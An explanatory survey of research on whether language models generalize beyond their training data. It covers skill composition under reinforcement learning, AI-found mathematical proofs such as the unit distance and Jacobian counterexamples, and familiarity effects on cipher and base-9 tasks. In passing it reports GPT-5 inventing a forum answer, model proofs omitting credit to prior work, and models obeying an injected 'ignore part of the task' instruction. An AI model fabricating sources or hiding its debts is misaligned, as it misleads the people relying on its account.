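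*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested models on artificial facts and found that the failure was caused by word order, not by an inability to understand what an inverse is. Models trained on facts in both orders answered questions in either direction almost equally well. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already used this idea as a remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They note that a bigger corpus doesn't solve the problem by itself, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

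This agrees with the influence scores of Grosse and colleagues, in which a sentence about Warsaw supports an answer only if its words come in the right order. It also complicates the formal requirement, because a fact can be in the corpus and still not be available to the model as a part to combine, since the model can retrieve it in only one direction.

### Practice at combining

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Sceptics argue that this can only bring out skills the model already has. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found an example of this in *Select and Improve*. Their problems used arithmetic with 11 numbers whose names had been shuffled. In some, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number, and in others it had to work out the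 starting number from the result. They first taught one copy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to reason forwards, another to reason backwards, and a third to do either.

On problems of six to nine steps, reinforcement learning raised the forwards-only copy's score from 57.0% to 58.3%. The score of the copy with both methods rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because it learned which method suited which kind of problem. It had already learned both methods in the earlier training.

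Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that combining skills can itself be a new skill. They invented 25 functions that alter a string of text and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B first learned what each function does on its own. The researchers then trained copies of the model further in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions left out of this further training.

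| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27–30% |

The last copy also solved 15% of problems with four functions, though it had practised only on pairs. Practice on pairs of string functions also helped with a number puzzle, as long as the model had already learned the puzzle's basic skills.

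Krishnamurthy and colleagues report a result in tension with this. They ran reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. The training helped a great deal if the model had earlier been trained on some two-part problems. Otherwise it did not help at all, even though the model could do each part separately. This may be because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on pairs, which it could sometimes solve already, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had to start with problems of at least three parts. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

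The two groups agree that mastering the parts is not enough, and other experiments support them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69%, but that models usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. He and colleagues compared training on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with training on sequences of operations. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on them and worked about as well for single operations. The gap was largest for problems that split into branches and later merged the results, where models trained on single operations performed those operations almost perfectly but scored nearly zero on the larger whole problems.

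Models trained on complex problems do not always do well on simpler ones. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) tested models on chains of logical inferences and found that accuracy dropped sharply on the shortest chains when the training data excluded those lengths.

Practice also helps with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and used the pairs for reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

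These models all had large pretraining corpora that may have contained similar combinations. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by pretraining a transformer from scratch on known chains of symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning did more than make existing solutions more frequent, because the original model should then have found them with enough attempts.

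### Familiar parts

Models handle new combinations of known parts much more easily than new parts. For *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) created biographies of invented people and asked questions that required linking two to five facts, some learned in training and some given in the prompt. A typical question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B either on these mixed questions or on questions that used only one of the two sources.

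| Test questions | Trained on mixed questions | Trained on each source separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of relations seen in training | 90.3% | 35.2% |
| New sequence of familiar relations | 76.3% | 28.2% |
| At least one relation that no training question used | 18.4% | 24.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still answered three quarters of the questions whose sequence of relations was new, so Cheng and colleagues' conclusion from the drop to 18% that such training leads to rote memorization is too strong. The model had learned to recombine the relations it had practised but not to include unpractised ones, even those such as "adviser" whose meaning it probably knew from pretraining. Reinforcement learning on mixed questions improved results on the unpractised relations, but mainly in the model that had first learned to use each source separately.

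Image models show the same pattern. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models to name properties such as shape and colour. None could handle properties it had never seen. On new combinations of known properties, accuracy mostly rose with the number of properties a test image shared with its closest training example.

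Even the arrangement of the parts can affect whether a model finds the rule that combines them. Xu and colleagues gave models all 16 examples of a code in which each of four letters controls four cells of a 4 × 4 grid, and asked for a program that generates them. A score of 100 means that the program has a separate rule for each letter, and 0 means that it is no more compact than a list of the examples. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, 57.1 for square blocks, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for scattered cells, although the logical structure was the same each time. With scattered cells, o3-mini made almost no errors, but its programs were close to a complete list of the examples. A row of a grid is an unbroken run of characters in text, which may be why o3-mini scored highest on that version.

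### Is it only recombination?

SCAN is designed so that every part and every rule is familiar from training, and a model only has to recombine them. Recombining them correctly still requires knowing which rules apply to which parts. To get "jump twice" right, a model has to treat "twice" as an operation on any verb, including one it has never seen with "twice". This is a small abstraction, and the recurrent networks mostly lacked it, even though they had stored thousands of similar commands. Recombination of this kind therefore depends on abstraction, though the rule may cover only a narrow range of inputs.

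The objection also conflates having the parts with being able to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) distinguishes the two and argues that a model may be able to learn a task even if it has never produced a complete solution, because it may already have all the parts. Yuan and colleagues' model, for example, had learned all 25 functions before it could reliably apply two in a row.

The objection is strongest when the prompt specifies which parts to use and in what order. SCAN commands, chains of string operations and nested functions all do this, so the model only has to follow the instructions. Most hard problems don't specify the steps. In the number puzzle Countdown, for example, a player must find a way to combine several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on puzzles with three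 or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the model solved nearly 70% of those with five numbers and about 40% of those with six. In another experiment, the training set left out every solution of the form A/B + C, along with all its four-number extensions, and the model still learned to produce solutions of this form. It already knew how to divide and add, but it had to discover that combining them this way would reach the target.

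## New mathematical results as evidence of novelty

A model that proves a statement nobody has proved before cannot have copied the proof from its training data. People can check the proof for errors, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a version written in formal code, so an argument that is fluent but wrong will be rejected. Few other kinds of output are both new and checkable. However, it is hard to know whether someone had already proved the statement.

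### Ten problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them that had been open for decades. The Decoder reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". Bloom marked a problem "open" on the site when he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature. Weil's post was soon deleted.

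GPT-5 found those papers by searching the web, so the episode is not evidence about what its weights contained. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a less public but more troubling case from the same period. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false arguments and an invented forum answer, it produced an elegant proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. The match is strong evidence of recall, but it is not conclusive, because the proof applies one classical theorem and two people might find it independently.

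In another experiment, Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper too recent to be in its training data. The paper proved that a common optimization method behaves well for step sizes up to 1/L, where L is an upper bound on how fast the function's slope can change. GPT-5 Pro extended the result to step sizes up to 1.5/L. A revised version of the paper had reached 1.75/L by a different proof. GPT-5 Pro's weaker result is better evidence of novelty than its perfect version of Alon's proof.

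Mathematicians now search the literature before they accept an AI solution as new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that this problem was the first on Bloom's site to be recognized as solved autonomously by AI with no known earlier solution. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument, and the Aristotle system produced the Lean proof. A forum participant with a record of finding earlier solutions to such problems looked for one and found none.

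For other results, this search has found comparable literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts about 60 entries in a community register for which AI needed no significant human help and nobody has found comparable literature. For about 25 more, people later found comparable literature. In a separate screening of 700 open Erdős problems, AI appeared to solve five for the first time and found existing solutions to eight.

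### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. A finer grid gives more. If five grid steps equal one unit, two points separated by 3 steps across and 4 steps up are also one unit apart, because 3² + 4² = 5².

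| Distance that becomes one unit | Partners of a point away from the edge | Pairs per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 12 | 6 |
| 65 steps | 36 | 18 |

Longer distances need a much larger grid, so the number of partners rises very slowly. Erdős's best grids give about *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra exponent, C/log log *n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen for every arrangement.

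OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that does not depend on *n*. Nine outside mathematicians published a simplified proof, with comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their version gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed number above zero disproves the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

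The construction starts from Erdős's grid. A grid point with coordinates *a* and *b* can represent the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős used only this number system and added more primes, for example by going from 5 to 65 = 5 × 13. The model kept the primes fixed and used an infinite series of larger number systems, each forming a grid in a space with more dimensions.

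The proof shows that such a grid has many moves that have length 1 in every coordinate, where each coordinate is itself a plane. It then projects a bounded block of grid points onto one of these planes. The moves still have length 1 there, so a point far enough from the block's edge has one partner at distance 1 for every move.

Extra dimensions help because they multiply both the number of points and the number of partners each point has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each added dimension multiplies the points by 100 and the average number of partners by 2. With *f* dimensions there are 100^*f* points with an average of 2^*f* partners each, and 2^*f* is the number of points raised to the power of about 0.15. This exponent does not shrink as *f* grows, which Erdős thought was impossible.

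Much of this was already known. Golod and Shafarevich had shown that suitable series of number systems exist, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a counting argument similar to the one used to find the moves. Other researchers had built error-correcting codes and sphere packings from such grids, but those problems involve many dimensions from the start. Alon and colleagues identify the growing number of dimensions as new in a problem about a flat plane.

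Sawin explains that people missed it because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one gives Erdős's result again, so nothing suggests that a series of them would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had also thought of letting the size grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

The nine differ on how original the proof is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation, but was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof of the conjecture, which he expected to need a major new idea. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had assembled them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to. Sébastien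 Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). They agree about most of the facts but disagree about whether an unexpected use of known tools counts as a new idea.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two neighbouring inputs to the same output, then it never sends any two inputs to the same output, and it can be reversed by another map that uses only addition and multiplication.

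In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem. The map takes three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three others, and it sends all of these inputs to (−1/4, 0, 0):

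(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

The last of its three formulas is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. For the second input, this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The remaining checks, including the condition on neighbouring inputs, take a little longer but need only routine algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program.

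Finding the map is much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel for the condition to hold. Three general formulas of this size have only 360 adjustable coefficients, 120 in each. Tao concludes that brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map, and writes that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle".

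Mathematicians later worked out an explanation that makes the result much less surprising. It starts with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three different inputs give the cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor, with the other two forming the quadratic. But changing the factors slightly moves the roots 1, 2 and 3 only slightly, and it remains clear which root came from the linear factor. Neighbouring inputs therefore give different outputs.

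This map has too many variables, and its inputs must also satisfy a condition that keeps the linear factor's root apart from the others. The map can disprove the conjecture only if the permitted inputs are equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that restricting the cubics in a particular way makes them equivalent. He can verify the equivalence by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

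Multiplying polynomials and comparing their roots are old techniques, so the counterexample can be described as a new combination of familiar methods. But the explanation came after the discovery and does not show whether Fable found the map in a similar way. The conjecture is still open for maps with two variables.

### Prime numbers and the Riemann hypothesis

Three later results concern the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had drawn on decades of earlier work to raise the share of zeros proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that this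 result seemed to provide one.

In October OpenAI's models proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but has many of the same consequences. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof connected old concepts in ways nobody had noticed and needed no new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

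Alpöge and Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis itself in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge traces the approach to Stepanov's proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in another part of number theory, but the new proof also had to replace a step of Stepanov's that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

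The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, which makes it hard to say more about its originality. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, which this one does not. Their objection is about understanding, but a checked proof of a statement that nobody had proved is new whether or not anyone can follow it.

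### Debts to earlier work

Wood notes that the model's unit distance paper did not properly cite closely related work. When a human author leaves out such work, colleagues assume the author did not know about it and had the ideas independently, but they can't assume this about a model that may have trained on the papers. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks the model's chain of thought probably shows that it used results by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

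Referees have made the same complaint about other AI proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), all three reviewers of one AI solution praised its exposition but asked for revisions because it did not cite similar arguments in the literature. The committee of outside experts that accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, also found that it did not properly credit the human work it builds on. These omissions make the model's contribution look larger than it is, but they don't mean the proofs are copies.

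Unpublished work is harder to rule out as a source. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been developing an approach with Alpöge, using OpenAI's tool Codex, and says he does not know how OpenAI reconstructed the details of that approach so quickly. According to his account, reported in Scientific American, Bubeck denied that the model had access to Buckmaster's prompts but would not say whether its training had included user data. If private drafts can enter the training data, a search of the published literature cannot prove that an idea is new.

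### Search and selection

Models can also try far more approaches than people can. Shankar says the unit distance model ran quickly through a vast array of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* records a similar shift in the August work on the zeta function. One copy of Claude spent three and a half hours on an idea that another copy had assigned to it, found that the idea led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. It made no network calls, so it did not look the answer up.

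Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, which helps in judging how much search can explain. An expert can replace a hint of *k* yes-or-no answers by trying all 2^*k* combinations. For the Navier–Stokes proof, The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* puts the number of agents at 10,000. Even if each agent had tried a new combination every second for all 88 hours, together they would have tried about 3.2 billion, enough to replace about 31 yes-or-no answers. Replacing ten more answers would take about a thousand times as many attempts.

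Search can therefore replace a short hint but not a long one. Gowers suspects that the unit distance proof needs only short hints, such as "look for a counterexample" and "try number systems of growing size". Larry Guth and Nets Katz brought surprising new tools into the field to prove a related conjecture, and he guesses that their proof would need a much longer series of hints.

Automatic checking makes large searches practical, because a program can discard failed proofs without taking up an expert's time. The public therefore mostly sees the successes. Wood warns that the unit distance result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The choice of problems is also selective. Fourteen of the 50 open-problem results in a table in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) concern Erdős problems, which are usually short to state and easy to find in a list.

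Problems chosen in advance give a fairer estimate of the success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and formally checked every solution. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The rate is low, but the organizers had picked problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. One genuine proof is enough to refute the claim that models can only copy, but estimating how often they can do more requires counting the failures too.

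### Known methods and new hypotheses

Most of these proofs recombine known techniques, and so does much human mathematics. Wood observes that powerful results often come from applying the ideas of one field to another. A proof is therefore not inferior to ordinary research just because it recombines known techniques. Recombination can also involve abstraction, since combining the parts correctly takes general rules, as it did with "jump twice".

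The label suits the quasi-Riemann proof, where the experts found no new concepts. If Maynard is right that the August result on the zeta function contains a new idea, the label fits that result less well. The unit distance proof lies between them, because its main novelty is to change what stays fixed and what grows.

Zahavy sets a higher standard for novelty in *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), arguing that language models cannot invent hypotheses to explain observations. None of the mathematical results tests this directly, because people had already stated each problem and what would count as a solution, whereas a scientist often has to work out what needs explaining. A model that derived general relativity from the physics of 1911 would be a much better counterexample to this claim.

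The cases do count against a broader version of the argument, that models cannot make any imaginative leap. While working on the unit distance problem, the model considered that any best arrangement might require an enormously complicated number system. It then suggested that this complexity might be "a source of possible counterexamples". This guess about where to look went against the prevailing opinion and turned out to be right. But it did not explain an observation, so it does not count against the narrower version of Zahavy's argument.

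A physics example in Bubeck and colleagues' paper shows how much a human can contribute just by choosing the question. Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation about black holes, and it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. He then asked about the simpler equation for flat space, which it solved. When he repeated the original question, it answered correctly. The model did the calculation, but Lupsasca already knew that nontrivial symmetries existed and which easier problem would lead to them.

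## Predicting where a model will be accurate on unfamiliar tasks

A new theorem is evidence that a model can go beyond its training corpus, but most users want to know in advance whether a model will get their own task right. If a model mostly recombines training text, its accuracy should fall as a task becomes less like the examples in the corpus. If it has learned a general procedure, its accuracy should depend on the task's difficulty, such as how many steps it takes, and should be no lower on an unfamiliar version than on a familiar one with the same number of steps.

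### Two forecasts for one cipher

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw", and moving each letter back three places decodes it. All 25 shifts use the same procedure, but some are much more common on the web. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and explanations of ciphers often start with a shift of 1. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12.

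Suppose a model decodes by counting through the alphabet and gets each count wrong 1% of the time. A seven-letter word with a shift of *k* takes 7*k* counts, so the chance of decoding it correctly is 0.99^(7*k*). The table compares this forecast with one based on familiarity, and with GPT-4's accuracy when McCoy and colleagues asked it to decode ordinary sentences without writing out its steps.

| Shift | In web text | Forecast from difficulty | Forecast from familiarity | GPT-4 |
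|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common | 93% | High | 82% |
| 2 | Rare | 87% | Low | 2% |
| 12 | Rare | 43% | Low | Under 3% |
| 13 | Common | 40% | High | At least 50% |

The 1% error rate is invented. No error rate could explain why GPT-4 succeeded with shifts of 1 and 3 (76%) and almost always failed with a shift of 2, but familiarity easily can.

The same study compared common and rare versions of other tasks:

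| Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to words | Add "-uv" instead | 39% | 13% |

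A second test makes it unlikely that reverse sorting is simply harder. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order, at 82% and 80%, and web text mentions these two orders for numbers about equally often.

Accuracy also depended on how familiar the answer was. When asked to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was an unlikely one, even though the procedure is the same in both cases.

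### When the model writes out its steps

Those tests mostly asked for an immediate answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings and write down each letter as it went. Its accuracy, which had been zero on most of the 25 shifts, rose to an average of 32%. Accuracy now also varied with difficulty, falling as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovering towards 25. We would expect this pattern from a model that can count in either direction, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one.

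But accuracy also jumped at 13, the shift that needs the most counting. The results for two of the shifts separate the effects:

| Correct answer | Shift of 4 (rare) | Shift of 13 (common) |
|---|---|---|
| A common word, such as "mariner" | 53% | 70% |
| A nonsense string, such as "xcbrouw" | 8% | 26% |

GPT-4 often wrote wrong letters in its steps but still gave the right answer. With common words, this could be spelling correction, as when the steps spell "staz" and the model answers "stay". Nonsense strings have no familiar word to correct to, yet GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps in 19 cases out of 100 with a shift of 13, and in only one with a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for 13, the more common shift, the model could also go directly from the coded text to the answer using a mapping it had memorized.

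GPT-4's accuracy was nearly perfect on an equivalent exercise with numbers in place of letters. It could therefore carry out the procedure, but not reliably on letters. Similarly, the models in an earlier section could add in ordinary digits but not in unfamiliar symbols.

To forecast success on individual strings, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. In simplified form:

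log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × log p(answer) + c × frequency of the shift + d × min(*k*, 26 − *k*)

The last term is the number of places to count in the shorter direction. All three features had a significant effect, so neither forecast was enough by itself. The formula reproduced the main trends in GPT-4's results. But it covers only the 25 shifts of one cipher, and a user with a different task would have to find new features and fit new weights.

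Training for reasoning narrowed the gap between common and rare tasks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview joined the first letters of words correctly 100% of the time and the second letters 99.9% of the time. It still used far more tokens on second letters, the rarer version of the task.

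The gap in accuracy returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model was much more accurate at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded cipher shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better on 13 when the answer was less likely. Its decoding accuracy ranged from 47% to 92% depending on how likely the answer was.

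### Arithmetic in base 9

You can also test for a general procedure by changing a rule and keeping the method. In base 9 addition, for example, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. There, 46 + 37 is 84, because 6 + 7 makes one nine with four left over, and 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8. Anyone who understands why carrying works in base 10 can do this with some care.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 two-digit sums in five bases:

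| Base | Answer only | With written steps | With written steps and 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 had understood the instructions, since it could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases. It did better in base 8 than in base 9, even though numbers are longer in base 8, so number length alone doesn't explain why base 9 is harder. Bases 8 and 16 are more common in text than 9 and 11 because programmers use them.

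Harder sums also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, especially in the unfamiliar base. When the sums grew from two digits to four, its accuracy with written steps fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. It therefore kept 85% of its two-digit accuracy in base 10, but only 38% in base 9.

Sixteen worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy in base 9, even though they can't contain the answers to most of the possible two-digit sums. This suggests that GPT-4 was not only reciting. It seems to have had much of what it needed for column addition in general but applied it poorly until it saw examples. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) mentions a well-known test built on a similar idea, François Chollet's ARC-AGI (2019), which uses unfamiliar abstract puzzles to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. By that standard, the improvement in base 9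 is as informative as the low starting score.

The size of the drop varied across Wu and colleagues' other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when they told it to count list items from 1 instead of 0. When they swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, its accuracy at judging whether openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would score 50%. On logic problems with premises rewritten to contradict common sense, its accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 82.7%. Models that did better on the normal version of a task usually did better on the altered one too, so Wu and colleagues regard reasoning and reciting as two ends of a scale.

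### School problems with new numbers

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem is a much milder test. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates and generated 50 variants of each. The steps stay the same and the numbers were meant to stay in a similar range, so a model with a general procedure should do equally well on the originals and the variants.

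Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. The originals had been public for years, so some models may have trained on them. Adding a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

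Part of the evidence in GSM-Symbolic is weaker than it looks. The paper highlights the gap between each model's best and worst scores across 50 sets of question variants, which was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But each set had only 100 questions, so a model with a constant 80% chance of answering each question correctly would show a gap of about 18 points by luck alone.

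Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison with 20 of the open models. Their analysis did not treat the 50 variants of each problem as independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant difference between originals and variants, and for 5 of those 8 the difference stopped being significant when they changed the prompt format in any of four ways.

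They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to the original study's claim. They measured this by summing the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question with 12, 40 and 250 scores 1.1 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 5.1, and each extra digit adds about 1. After they controlled for this score, the difference was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. Harder arithmetic may therefore explain some of the apparent dependence on familiar questions, although large numbers are also rarer in training data, so the score mixes difficulty with familiarity. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a drop, because a test with only 100 originals to compare against could easily miss a small one.

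Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests, with several kinds of change at up to five levels of severity, and ran them on four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and new layouts well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences, but the weaker GPT-4o mini still failed on them. These sentences differed from the misleading clauses of 2024, so the results are not directly comparable, but for better models the wording of a school problem no longer predicts failure well.

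Two kinds of change still caused trouble for all four models. One was an added instruction that contradicted the task, such as a command to ignore part of it, though a model that obeys such a command has not necessarily failed at mathematics. The other was an impossible premise, which the models should have pointed out but tended to calculate an answer from anyway. They were much better at noticing when a problem left out essential information.

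### Facts, translations and code

For models with public training data, researchers can measure familiarity directly. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, matched phrases in test questions with related phrases in the correct answers and counted how often both occur in the same training document:

expected probability = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

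Suppose "first man on the Moon" occurs 10,000 times and 6,000 documents contain both that phrase and "Neil Armstrong". The expected probability is then 0.6. The researchers checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to phrases with higher expected probabilities. They measured this with a rank correlation that they call "distributional memorization".

The correlation exceeded 0.35 for trivia questions and rose with model size. It exceeded 0.25 for the knowledge questions in a broad exam but fell as models grew. Translation and school mathematics showed no significant correlation. This agrees with the influence scores in an earlier section, which also differed between factual and calculated answers.

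In translation, larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the corpus, which suggests that they were not looking up stored translations. Yet their translations were better for languages with more matching phrases in the corpus, such as French, than for those with fewer, such as Hungarian. Familiarity with a language therefore predicted how well a model translated it, even though the frequency of a particular phrase did not predict the model's choice of words.

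The Pythia models that made up most of the study got less than 5% of the mathematics problems right, so the absence of correlation is poor evidence that they had learned a general procedure for solving them.

Wang and colleagues also rewrote the instructions at the start of the prompt in two versions, one more similar to the training data than the other. OLMo 7B answered 36.4% of trivia questions correctly with the more similar version and 29.8% with the less similar one. On mathematics, it did slightly better with the less similar version, at 3.1% against 2.5%.

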